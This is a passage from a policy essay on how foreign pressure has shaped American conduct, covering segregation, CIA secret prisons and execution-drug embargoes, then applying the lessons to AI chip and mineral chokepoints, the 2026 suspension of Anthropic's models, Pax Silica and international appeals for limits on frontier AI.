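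The Cold War also helped segregationists. *Brown and Red* (Briker and Driver 2022) shows that governors, senators and the director of the FBI were among those who linked anticommunism to preserving segregation. Before *Brown*, at least one federal court used anticommunism to justify rejecting a challenge to segregation. Herman Talmadge, the governor of Georgia at the time of the ruling, complained that the country was reshaping itself to please Moscow and asked, "Who cares what Pravda prints?" This reaction looks much like the backlash that foreign criticism causes in China. It did not prevail in the United States, partly because the officials who dealt with foreigners wanted segregation to end and the NAACP had already put a case before the Supreme Court.

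The government could also improve its image without changing much. The State Department sent Black speakers abroad to describe progress, and seized the passport of William Patterson, who had delivered a 1951 petition to the UN accusing the United States of genocide. After *Brown*, American officials planned to show audiences in ninety countries a film of Black and white children going to school together. But the Court let southern states desegregate slowly, and a decade later only about one in a hundred Black pupils in the South attended school with white children. The Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* had called the ruling a gesture "intended for export", which was propaganda but a fair description of its effect in much of the South during that decade.

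Mass protest, above all in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, did more than the ruling to produce the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Foreign opinion still mattered, since restaurants in Maryland were turning away diplomats from newly independent African states. According to Blevins's notes on Dudziak's 2000 book *Cold War Civil Rights*, the Vietnam War had replaced race as the main target of foreign criticism by 1966. Dudziak suggests that this may have weakened support for deeper reform at home. Most plausibly, the Cold War made federal officials more willing to help a movement that was already forcing the government to act.

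### Secret prisons and torture after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration authorised the CIA to hold suspected terrorists in secret and to use methods such as waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel he is drowning. Johnson, Mora and Schmidt also describe prisoners locked in coffin-sized boxes and kept awake for more than 100 hours. The agency seized people abroad and flew them to its own prisons or to other governments for interrogation, a practice called rendition. The CIA therefore needed foreign airports, intelligence services and buildings.

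On 2 November 2005 the *Washington Post* revealed that some of the CIA's prisons were in Eastern Europe. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, asked Dick Marty, a Swiss senator and former prosecutor, to investigate. Marty had no power to compel witnesses and relied largely on flight records and anonymous intelligence sources. In June 2006 he accused fourteen European governments of colluding with the CIA, and a year later he concluded that Poland and Romania had hosted its prisons.

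In February 2003, CIA officers abducted an Egyptian cleric known as Abu Omar from a Milan street and sent him to Egypt, where he said interrogators tortured him. Italian prosecutors took the case to court, and in November 2009 a Milan court convicted 23 Americans in their absence. Higher courts later convicted three more. None of the 26 served a prison sentence in Italy. Successive Italian governments declined to seek their extradition, and Italian presidents pardoned some of them.

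Germany was just as careful with the United States. In January 2007, prosecutors in Munich obtained arrest warrants for thirteen people over the abduction of Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen whom the CIA had mistaken for someone else. According to a leaked cable, an American diplomat warned Berlin that pursuing the suspects internationally would harm relations. The German government did not request their extradition.

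The European Court of Human Rights has no authority over the United States, but it could rule against the countries that helped the CIA. It found violations by Macedonia in 2012, Poland in 2014, Italy in 2016, and Lithuania and Romania in 2018. These judgments all came after President Obama banned the CIA's methods, so they cannot explain the ban. They may make European governments more reluctant to host CIA prisons again.

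*Breaking the Ban?* (Schmidt and Sikkink 2019) finds that American torture did not change human rights trends worldwide, but did affect the conduct of states that assisted it, especially those with weak legal institutions. European law may do the most good in the states that assisted.

### What ended the CIA programme

The US Senate Intelligence Committee studied the CIA's records and published a summary in 2014. It reported that after the *Washington Post* article appeared, one host government demanded that the agency close its prison, and the CIA moved the prisoners out. The committee concluded that by 2006 the programme had effectively ended because of press disclosures, reduced cooperation from other nations, and legal and oversight concerns. This is unusually strong evidence of foreign leverage, since it comes from internal records and the CIA could not replace other countries' cooperation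 itself. But the exposure began with an American newspaper, before Marty had started work.

American institutions dealt more directly with the interrogation methods. In December 2005 Congress banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of prisoners in American custody anywhere. The sponsor, Senator John McCain, had survived torture in Vietnam. In June 2006 the Supreme Court ruled in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that the minimum protections of the Geneva Conventions applied to the conflict with al-Qaeda, which exposed interrogators to possible prosecution for war crimes. That September President Bush publicly acknowledged the CIA prisons and moved fourteen prisoners to the military prison at Guantánamo Bay.

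Bush kept the programme, however. The CIA used coercive methods until November 2007, and in March 2008 Bush vetoed a bill that would have held the agency to the army's interrogation rules. Obama imposed those rules two days after taking office in January 2009, and Congress wrote them into law in 2015. Johnson and colleagues note that the CIA had apparently dropped its most coercive methods before Obama arrived. The 2008 election therefore did more to stop a president from authorising the worst abuse again than to end it. European pressure doesn't explain the end of waterboarding either, because the CIA last used it in 2003, before any of the inquiries.

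Sikkink's chapter *The United States and torture* (2013) examines whether the spiral model works in the American case. The model fits only partly, because the United States had already accepted the norm against torture by ratifying the UN Convention against Torture in 1994 and later retreated from it.

Some of the later steps seem to fit the pattern. The administration denied that it tortured anyone, then made concessions. Touring Europe in December 2005 amid the outcry over the prisons, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said that the convention's ban on cruel treatment bound American personnel wherever they were. Congress was about to pass McCain's bill, so she also had domestic reasons to say this. The United States did not reach the last stage, because it never prosecuted the officials who had authorised the methods.

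### The embargo on execution drugs

Most American executions are by lethal injection, and for decades states began the procedure with sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic. Only one American company, Hospira, made it. Production problems caused a shortage in 2010, before any foreign government had acted. Hospira planned to resume production at a factory in Italy, but Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that none would go to executioners. Hospira said it could not guarantee this, and in January 2011 it stopped making the drug.

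European restrictions on execution drugs closely followed the boomerang pattern. American states had been buying thiopental from a small wholesaler in London. Lawyers for condemned prisoners found out where the drug was coming from, and Reprieve, a British legal charity, took the matter to the courts and the press. Britain restricted exports in November 2010. In December 2011 the European Union required exporters of thiopental and similar anaesthetics to get permission, which governments were to refuse if prisons might use the drugs in executions.

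Manufacturers added their own controls. Many states had switched to another anaesthetic, pentobarbital, and in July 2011 its Danish maker, Lundbeck, began screening American orders to keep it out of prisons. In 2016 Pfizer blocked sales of its drugs for use in executions, which closed the last open-market source of federally approved execution drugs. These companies lost little by refusing, because they earned almost nothing from executions and risked their reputations by supplying them.

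In 2013 Missouri planned to execute Allen Nicklasson with propofol, an anaesthetic that American hospitals use every day and that came mostly from a German company. Doctors feared that the EU would restrict propofol exports too, and Governor Jay Nixon called off the execution. European pressure worked because it threatened patient care as well as executions, which gave American doctors a reason to object. But Missouri executed Nicklasson seven weeks after the original date, using pentobarbital from a pharmacy it refused to name.

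Several other states also found a substitute for the anaesthetic, the sedative midazolam. Oklahoma used it in April 2014 to execute Clayton Lockett, who writhed, tried to speak and died 43 minutes after the execution began. The Supreme Court nevertheless allowed midazolam in 2015, by five votes to four. At the hearing Justice Samuel Alito, who later voted with the majority, asked whether judges should tolerate a "guerrilla war" against the death penalty, which suggests that the embargo had irritated him. Texas and other states bought drugs from compounding pharmacies, which mix them to order under lighter federal oversight, and legislatures passed laws to hide suppliers' names.

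Some states abandoned lethal injection drugs. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024. Louisiana, which had gone 15 years without an execution because it couldn't get drugs, followed in March 2025. That month South Carolina executed Brad Sigmon by firing squad, according to Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year*. The new methods may be crueller. Anthony Boyd, a prisoner in Alabama, asked for a firing squad because he expected nitrogen to suffocate him slowly. The Supreme Court refused to intervene, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that it had denied him "the barest form of mercy", as quoted in the Davis Vanguard's *Surge in Death Penalty Cases Results in 47 Executions Across 11 States* (2026).

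### What happened to the number of executions

The annual figures below follow the count by the Death Penalty Information Center (2026), a research group that criticises how states apply the death penalty. The 2026 figure comes from Axios' *America is seeing an uptick in executions* (2026).

| Year | Executions | Year | Executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 52 | 2018 | 25 |
| 2010 | 46 | 2019 | 22 |
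| 2011 | 43 | 2020 | 17 |
| 2012 | 43 | 2021 | 11 |
| 2013 | 39 | 2022 | 18 |
| 2014 | 35 | 2023 | 24 |
| 2015 | 28 | 2024 | 25 |
| 2016 | 20 | 2025 | 47 |
| 2017 | 23 | 2026 | 24 by early September |

By 2010, executions had already fallen by half from their 1999 peak of 98, so the embargo may not explain the decline that followed. Juries were imposing far fewer death sentences, and courts were blocking some executions for reasons unrelated to the embargo. The pandemic then delayed many executions in 2020 and 2021.

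The Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI Year End Report 2025* (2025) attributes the national rise in executions that year to Florida's governor. The state carried out 19 executions in 2025, up from one in 2024. The centre's director told Axios that the Trump administration had also urged states on. Lethal-injection drugs had little to do with the rise. Public support for capital punishment was falling. NPR's *Executions nearly doubled in the U.S. last year, and soared abroad* (2026) cites a Gallup poll that put it at 52 per cent of Americans, the lowest share since 1972.

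Individual states provide better evidence than the national total. Ohio has executed nobody since 2018. Its governor, Mike DeWine, said he feared that drug companies would stop selling medicines to other state agencies if Ohio used their products in executions. According to Death Penalty Focus' *The US is on track to execute more people this year*, he is delaying executions until the legislature adopts another method. Louisiana's long pause in executions is also evidence of the shortage's effect. The embargo probably delayed many executions and prevented some, since prisoners died or won appeals in the meantime. It has not led any state to renounce the death penalty, and it encouraged secrecy. The Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* found that officials barred journalists from watching executions in the first half of 2026.

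### Why pressure worked in these cases

| | Segregation | CIA prisons | Execution drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main period | 1946 to 1965 | 2005 to 2009 | 2010 onwards |
| What Washington or the states needed | Goodwill in Asia, Africa and Latin America | Foreign territory and cooperation | Anaesthetics from a few suppliers |
| Result | Federal support for desegregation | Prisons closed | Executions delayed, methods changed |
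| Main rival explanation | Black protest, lawsuits and votes | Congress, the Supreme Court and the 2008 election | Fewer death sentences and court rulings |
| Way round | Publicity abroad, slow enforcement | Guantánamo, no prosecutions | Other drugs, secrecy, nitrogen |

In each case, outsiders controlled something specific that Americans could not quickly replace. The Soviet Union gave other countries an alternative to American leadership, which made their good opinion valuable to the United States, although the Soviets did not intend to help Black Americans. Americans were also already fighting over each practice in court or in Congress. Foreign pressure gave one side a better argument or more time, and it probably would have achieved little without that side.

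The foreigners who succeeded mostly did so by withholding something. A host government told the CIA to leave, and a drug company declined an order. Neither had to punish an American, and Washington had little reason to retaliate. When Italian and German prosecutors tried to imprison CIA officers, their own governments held back to protect relations with the United States. But withholding works only until the target finds a substitute, which took Missouri seven weeks and Louisiana 15 years. Supply chokepoints in AI have the same weakness.

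## What other countries could withhold from the American and Chinese AI industries

European governments and companies delayed American executions by refusing to supply a few cheap drugs. Frontier AI companies also depend on foreign suppliers, for products that are much harder to replace. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A Taiwanese company makes most of those chips, and two Korean companies make most of the fast memory that goes with them. Analysts call a stage of a supply chain a chokepoint when it has so few suppliers that they can cut others off.

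Most of these suppliers are in middle powers, states with considerable diplomatic or economic weight but less than the United States or China. An American or Chinese advocate of limits on AI could in principle ask one of these governments to make its exports conditional on restraint.

### What each holder could stop

The table lists the main levers. The speeds are rough estimates, because nobody has tried most of these cut-offs against the United States.

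| Lever | Who holds it | What a cut-off would stop, and how fast | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands: ASML makes 100% of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines | New chip factories, over a year or more; existing ones sooner if ASML also stopped servicing them | American controls on ASML's parts; Chinese controls on rare earths |
| Chip manufacture | Taiwan: TSMC had about 70% of contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 | Most new AI chips, within months | American tariffs and weaker support against China |
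| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea: SK Hynix and Samsung had about 80% of sales in 2025 | Most new AI chips, within weeks or months | American tariffs and limits on Korean factories in China |
| Critical minerals | China: nearly all primary gallium and about 90% of rare-earth refining | Parts for chips and chipmaking machines, once stocks run out | American tariffs and chip controls |
| European market | European Union: about 450 million people | Sales in Europe, at once | American tariffs; loss of access to models |
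| Data centre sites | Gulf states and others, though the United States had about 75% of AI supercomputing capacity in 2025 and China 15% | Computing in that country, at once | Loss of American chips |
| Energy | Canada (some electricity); Germany and Japan (gas turbines) | Some new data centres, over months or years | American tariffs |

The hardware cut-offs would slow the building of new data centres, but none would shut down a model that is already running, since the chips in existing data centres would keep working. Advocates of restraint might be content with slower construction, but a measure that works slowly also gives the target time to retaliate or find another supplier.

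Withholding memory chips would probably have the quickest effect because they are already scarce. Qi and Yin (2026), in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relay a Wall Street Journal report that demand from data centres had caused a shortage and pushed up prices. Apple had responded by testing chips from two Chinese makers, against the wishes of the US commerce secretary. Those chips were for ordinary devices and would not replace the Korean memory in AI servers, but Apple's response shows how quickly a large buyer starts looking for other suppliers.

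Other countries already withhold most of the AI hardware they could deny China, at Washington's request. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers in late 2024, and that December Washington extended its controls to Korean high-bandwidth memory. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* describes how the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan had backed the American controls of October 2022. A government can't threaten to withhold what it already withholds, but it could offer to resume sales if China accepted limits on AI, though it would need American consent.

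### Minerals, markets and power

China has used a chokepoint against the United States and won concessions. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, which go into magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment. Three weeks later the two governments agreed to a truce. Beijing suspended the new controls for a year, while Washington cut a tariff and suspended a rule that had extended its own export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. This is good evidence that material leverage can move the United States, but the state applying it was another great power bargaining over trade.

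China can use the same minerals against the other holders. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a report that month that ASML relies on Chinese rare earths for critical components. According to SEMI Europe's *June EU Policy Brief* (2026), China has since further restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which has affected European supplies. China had already retaliated against the Netherlands in the autumn of 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based there. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, European carmakers ran short of simple chips, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order it had used to take control.

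The European Union could withhold access to its customers. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and to have a model withdrawn from the European market. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been less firm about other parts of the Act, proposing in November 2025 to postpone most of the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

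Withholding market access works quickly when the demand is small. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline there. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. Complying with a demand to stop training larger models would cost a company far more, and the company might prefer to leave Europe. The EU's AI Act would also give regulators little power over a model that a company used only inside the United States. European enforcement became riskier in August 2025, when President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies.

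Data centre sites and energy give outsiders the least leverage, because both great powers have plenty of their own. The United Arab Emirates could close the campus that American companies are building in Abu Dhabi, but it needs American licences for the chips inside. Ontario tried to use electricity as leverage in March 2025, when its premier put a 25 per cent surcharge on power sold to three American states in protest at tariffs. The next day Trump threatened to double the tariff on Canadian steel and aluminium, and the premier suspended the surcharge within hours.

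### Whether ASML gave the Dutch any leverage

If any middle power has leverage over the AI industry, it should be the Netherlands. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* tests this through interviews with former senior American and Dutch officials about a dispute over ASML's sales to China.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of its own chipmaking equipment to China and pressed its allies to do the same. It wanted the Dutch to stop ASML selling China immersion DUV machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips. The two governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, and the Dutch announced controls that June. But they issued licences that let ASML keep shipping for several months. ASML reportedly sent China 21 DUV machines in October 2023 and another 16 in November, and China's share of its sales rose from 14 to 29 per cent in a year.

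The governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked the licences soon after the Americans found out about the shipments. The interviews therefore suggest that this was not a small country using its position to gain time, although it looks that way. In October 2023 Washington claimed authority over some Dutch machines simply because they contained American parts. The Dutch regained control of those exports in September 2024 by adopting matching rules.

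Washington could have used a stronger legal power from the start that covered foreign goods made with American technology. A former official called it a "pistol on the table". Asked why the Biden administration had waited, the former American officials mostly mentioned its commitment to alliances, and some had worried that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None mentioned a fear that the Dutch would retaliate.

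The United States has little to fear from a Dutch refusal to supply EUV machines because ASML depends on the United States too. Its subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for the machines, which ASML builds under a licence from the US Department of Energy. If the Dutch withheld the machines, Washington could stop ASML from making them.

Former American officials have some reason to play down a threat they once faced. The Dutch also never threatened to withhold machines from American chipmakers, so the case can't show how Washington would have responded. It does show that American officials didn't take the possibility seriously enough for it to affect their decisions, and leverage depends on the target believing the threat is serious.

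Dylan concludes that a middle power must have a chokepoint that the great power cannot easily replace, lose less from a cut-off than the great power does, and be able to survive retaliation for long enough. The Netherlands meets the first condition but probably not the other two. China met all three with rare earths, at least for the few weeks the dispute lasted.

The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, is testing Dutch resolve again. It would ban all exports of immersion DUV machines to China, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. It would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold there. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls or face American restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). Lawmakers want to attach the bill to the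 annual defence bill, which Congress expects to take up in December 2026.

On 26 November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He promised to keep resisting even if Congress passed the MATCH Act (Xinhua 2026, *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act*). *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma 2026) relays a Reuters report that the Dutch would first ask Washington not to enforce the law, then work with the EU to limit its impact and consider countermeasures.

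That is a more open threat than the Dutch made in 2023, but its purpose is to let ASML keep selling to China. Quell reports that the company expects about 20 per cent of this year's sales to come from there. ASML (2026) forecast total sales of €43 to 45 billion, so its sales to China would be worth roughly €9 billion. The rest would come from customers elsewhere, many of them expanding to meet demand for AI. Withholding machines for safety reasons would mean giving up some of that much larger business.

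### The American cut-off of June 2026

In early June 2026, the American developer Anthropic offered governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries access to Mythos, its most capable model. On 12 June, the company received a US government order to cut off all foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for general use, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

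The government feared that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Officials then let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos before restoring general access on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to let the government test new frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns.

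Washington and an American company negotiated the settlement. In Bove's account, foreign governments played no part in it, although their citizens had also lost access. Private protests may have helped, but Anthropic's lost sales and the disruption to American customers are enough to explain the quick reversal.

A single letter had cut off every foreign customer at once, so joining a coalition would not protect a country from this kind of retaliation. But such a measure hurts Washington more as its companies lose more customers, which may limit how long it can last.

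China may soon be able to apply the same pressure. Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026).

### Pax Silica and the Chinese alternative

Washington has also been organising the countries that hold the chokepoints. In December 2025 it announced Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on securing the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Qatar, Britain and the United Arab Emirates as early signatories, and notes that the Netherlands was missing. The Dutch joined in June 2026, saying that membership would help them keep their leading role in chips, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance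 and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026). Sjoerdsma signed the declaration on the same trip to Washington on which he lobbied against the MATCH Act. Euronext's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* reports that he warned there against "cooperation by force". The European Union, Germany and Greece also joined in June.

In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. Qi and Yin report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai and that China promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years. China also offers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without China's continuing permission.

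Reuters then obtained an undated State Department draft letter addressed to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. The draft said that belonging to Pax Silica was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It did not name China, but an American official said countries "can't have it both ways". Reuters could not determine when Washington would send the letter or whether it would change the wording first. Only Kazakhstan, which has minerals that both sides want, was then known to have joined both groups. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* describes its position.

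A country that has to choose loses much of its bargaining power, since it can no longer hint that it might turn to the other side. But the draft shows that Washington thinks these countries' choices matter, because it would have no reason to press Kazakhstan if it could easily get the minerals elsewhere.

### Proposals for joint action by middle powers

Most of the proposals aim to secure access to AI. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two Carnegie Endowment colleagues, 2026) argues that a country's best strategy depends on how fast frontier AI improves and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives. A chokepoint is most valuable if progress is fast and the gap is large, because Washington will then have the strongest reasons to restrict access. If open-weight models stay close behind, losing access matters less.

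Chatham House, the London think tank, has advised middle powers to specialise until they are indispensable in one part of the supply chain. Other proposals call for governments to combine the assets they already hold. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power alone can match American or Chinese AI, but that together they can preserve some freedom of choice. *The Future's Not Set* proposes pooling chokepoints and trading them for access to frontier models, though it concedes that the Dutch case is discouraging.

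*How can the middle powers avoid getting…*, by the research group Forethought, considers what would happen if the United States accepted "chips for frontier access" and later broke the deal. By then the United States might have AI so powerful that it no longer needed its allies' chips. As a late-stage remedy, the paper suggests a kill switch that would let the allies destroy American data centres. It is hard to imagine any American government agreeing to this under present conditions.

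*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* calls for restraint instead, through a treaty whose members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with countries outside a system of inspections. Penalties would grow as an outsider's research became more dangerous, from export controls to sanctions and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. Members would impose each penalty together so that the target could not single out the first to act. The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population.

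The threshold is meant to keep a small group from provoking a great power too early, but it would be hard to reach. The European Union, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia together easily meet the output requirement, yet they have less than a tenth of the world's population. They would need India or a long list of other populous countries, many of which are more concerned with not missing out on AI than with slowing it down.

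Dependence is the most common objection to such coalitions. The columnist Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Coalition members would also be commercial rivals, as ASML and Japan's Nikon are in immersion DUV machines. If South Korea withheld memory, the American company Micron would gain customers. Most of the important suppliers' governments have also joined Pax Silica, which Washington uses to promote common export controls. Its declaration doesn't bind them, but they could hardly withhold exports from the United States without effectively leaving Pax Silica.

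Seeking access to American models can also make it harder to seek restraint. Washington gives up little by letting an ally use a model, and American companies earn money from it, so even modest leverage might be enough to secure access. Getting Washington to slow the development of AI would take far more pressure, because it would mean giving up what Washington sees as an advantage over China. A country that trades its chips for access has also used its leverage, and it then benefits from every improvement in the models it has been promised. A coalition built to secure access might therefore be a poor starting point for seeking restraint, unless its members became frightened of the technology.

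### Whether any government has used these levers for safety

There is no well-known case of a government threatening to withhold chips, chipmaking machines, minerals or energy unless the United States or China made frontier AI safer. The threats described above were about trade, tariffs and control of companies. In its best-known attempt to use chips as leverage, in September 2025, Taiwan announced export restrictions on South Africa, which had ordered it to move its representative office out of the capital. Taiwan suspended the restrictions two days later. A government might have made a threat over AI safety in private, but advocates can't build on a threat they don't know about.

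Governments have been more willing to withhold access to their markets. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the American company xAI's chatbot, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Both restored access within weeks, after xAI promised better safeguards. The company could meet this narrow demand without slowing its research. The European AI Act goes further by making developers assess dangers such as losing control of a model before they sell it in Europe. Europe has not yet used the Act to keep an American frontier model off its market on those grounds.

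The US government came closest to withholding frontier AI for safety reasons when it cut off Mythos and Fable over the risk of misuse. It had the legal power to act within a day and did not need to fear retaliation from Anthropic. Foreign governments that want limits on frontier AI have mostly asked for them through the United Nations and other diplomatic channels, without attaching a penalty.

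## Appeals through the United Nations and smaller states for limits on AI

Between September 2025 and November 2026, scientists, campaigners and heads of government made six prominent appeals for limits on frontier AI. The appeals threatened no penalties and relied on moral leverage, which can work only if Washington and Beijing care what the people making the appeals think of them.

| Date | Appeal | Who made it | What they asked for |
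|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | More than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures | An international agreement on AI red lines by the end of 2026 |
| September 2026 | Moratorium call | More than 60 civil society organisations and experts | A worldwide halt to frontier AI |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory testing, shared incident reports and perhaps a new international institution |
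| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | France, with other governments and AI companies | A common way to evaluate frontier models and manage their risks |
| 23 November 2026 | Bridgetown summit | The UN and Barbados | Talks on a global framework for AI risks |
| 30 November 2026 | Manchester Compact | Britain | An agreement that humans must always keep control of AI |

### The calls from scientists and campaigners

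An AI red line is a use or capability of AI that states would agree to forbid. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives examples, such as letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons or releasing AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. The organisers don't endorse any particular line and leave that choice to scientists and diplomats, but they want the agreement to be robustly enforced.

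The original signatories included ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The list has since grown to more than 300 people and 90 organisations. Not specifying the red lines probably made the call easier to sign, but it also gave governments no text to accept or refuse. In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement it called for.

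Soviet dissidents could quote a document that Moscow had signed, but campaigners for red lines on AI are still seeking one. For most of the red lines they give as examples, they therefore have no promise to hold the American and Chinese governments to. The main exception is nuclear launch, because President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

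The call for a moratorium went further. It appears in Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*, and by 9 October the Nigerian free-expression group Media Rights Agenda had joined it, along with other members of the international network IFEX (Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026)). A halt is simpler to describe than a list of red lines, but the United States and China would have to give up far more under it, since both would have to stop work they consider vital to their power.

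### The calls from governments

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the leaders' call as the UN General Assembly gathered in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. A day after the launch, 21 countries supported the call, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

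The first signatories included the Netherlands, Germany, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, which all hold some of the supply levers described earlier but didn't offer to use them. Japan, South Korea, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. The text never mentions the United States or China, which made it safer to sign but also makes it easy for either government to treat the criticism as meant for someone else.

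France instead appealed directly to the companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms. The American companies thus accepted principles from abroad while their government rejected global control of AI. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. CeSIA, a French AI safety group that helped organise the red lines call, complained that the Paris Call had no means of enforcement.

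More than 250 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the Bridgetown summit in Barbados. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to start talks on a risk framework that would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica (2026). He wanted them to develop it within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep pressing member states.

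Two leaders at Bridgetown proposed measures closer to material leverage. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, said that her government should be able to cut off a frontier model in an emergency and that this should be "a condition of the sale". Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so losing its business would barely affect an AI company. President Emmanuel Macron of France, speaking by video, argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to get access to markets. His idea could matter much more if the European Union adopted it, but so far it is only a proposal.

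A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The United States and China are both members, so British diplomats can put a text to them directly, but the group works by consensus, so either could weaken or block it. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so he will be asking other countries for commitments that Britain has not yet written into a law of its own.

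### Why this is closer to an inverse boomerang

Few of these appeals began the way a boomerang does, with people shut out by their own government. The lead organisers of the red lines call came from CeSIA and The Future Society, an AI policy think tank. The other four appeals made after the moratorium call came from governments or the UN.

In *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017), the political scientist Christopher Pallas examines a related pattern, the inverse boomerang, in which activists in rich countries who have made little progress at home recruit partners in poorer ones. The partners usually have less power than the activists' own governments, but they add legitimacy, because a demand backed by people in many countries looks less like the private concern of a few experts.

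The red lines call partly fits this description. Its American supporters face a government that rejects global rules, and its signatory organisations include groups in Bangladesh, Nepal and the Gambia. The leaders' call fits poorly. Støre and Stubb had their own reasons for making it, since a model built in California can break into computers in Oslo, and on the public evidence they were not passing on a request from frustrated Americans.

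Pallas's pattern also raises the question of whose priorities such a campaign serves. At Bridgetown, participants wanted help to keep frontier models under human control, but they also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for countries that have few. The summit's formal Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. These aims can be compatible, since a country needs some expertise to test a model. But campaigners who want less AI can't be sure of support from a government that wants to expand its own, especially if an American or Chinese company offers to supply the chips.

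### Who supplies the domestic link

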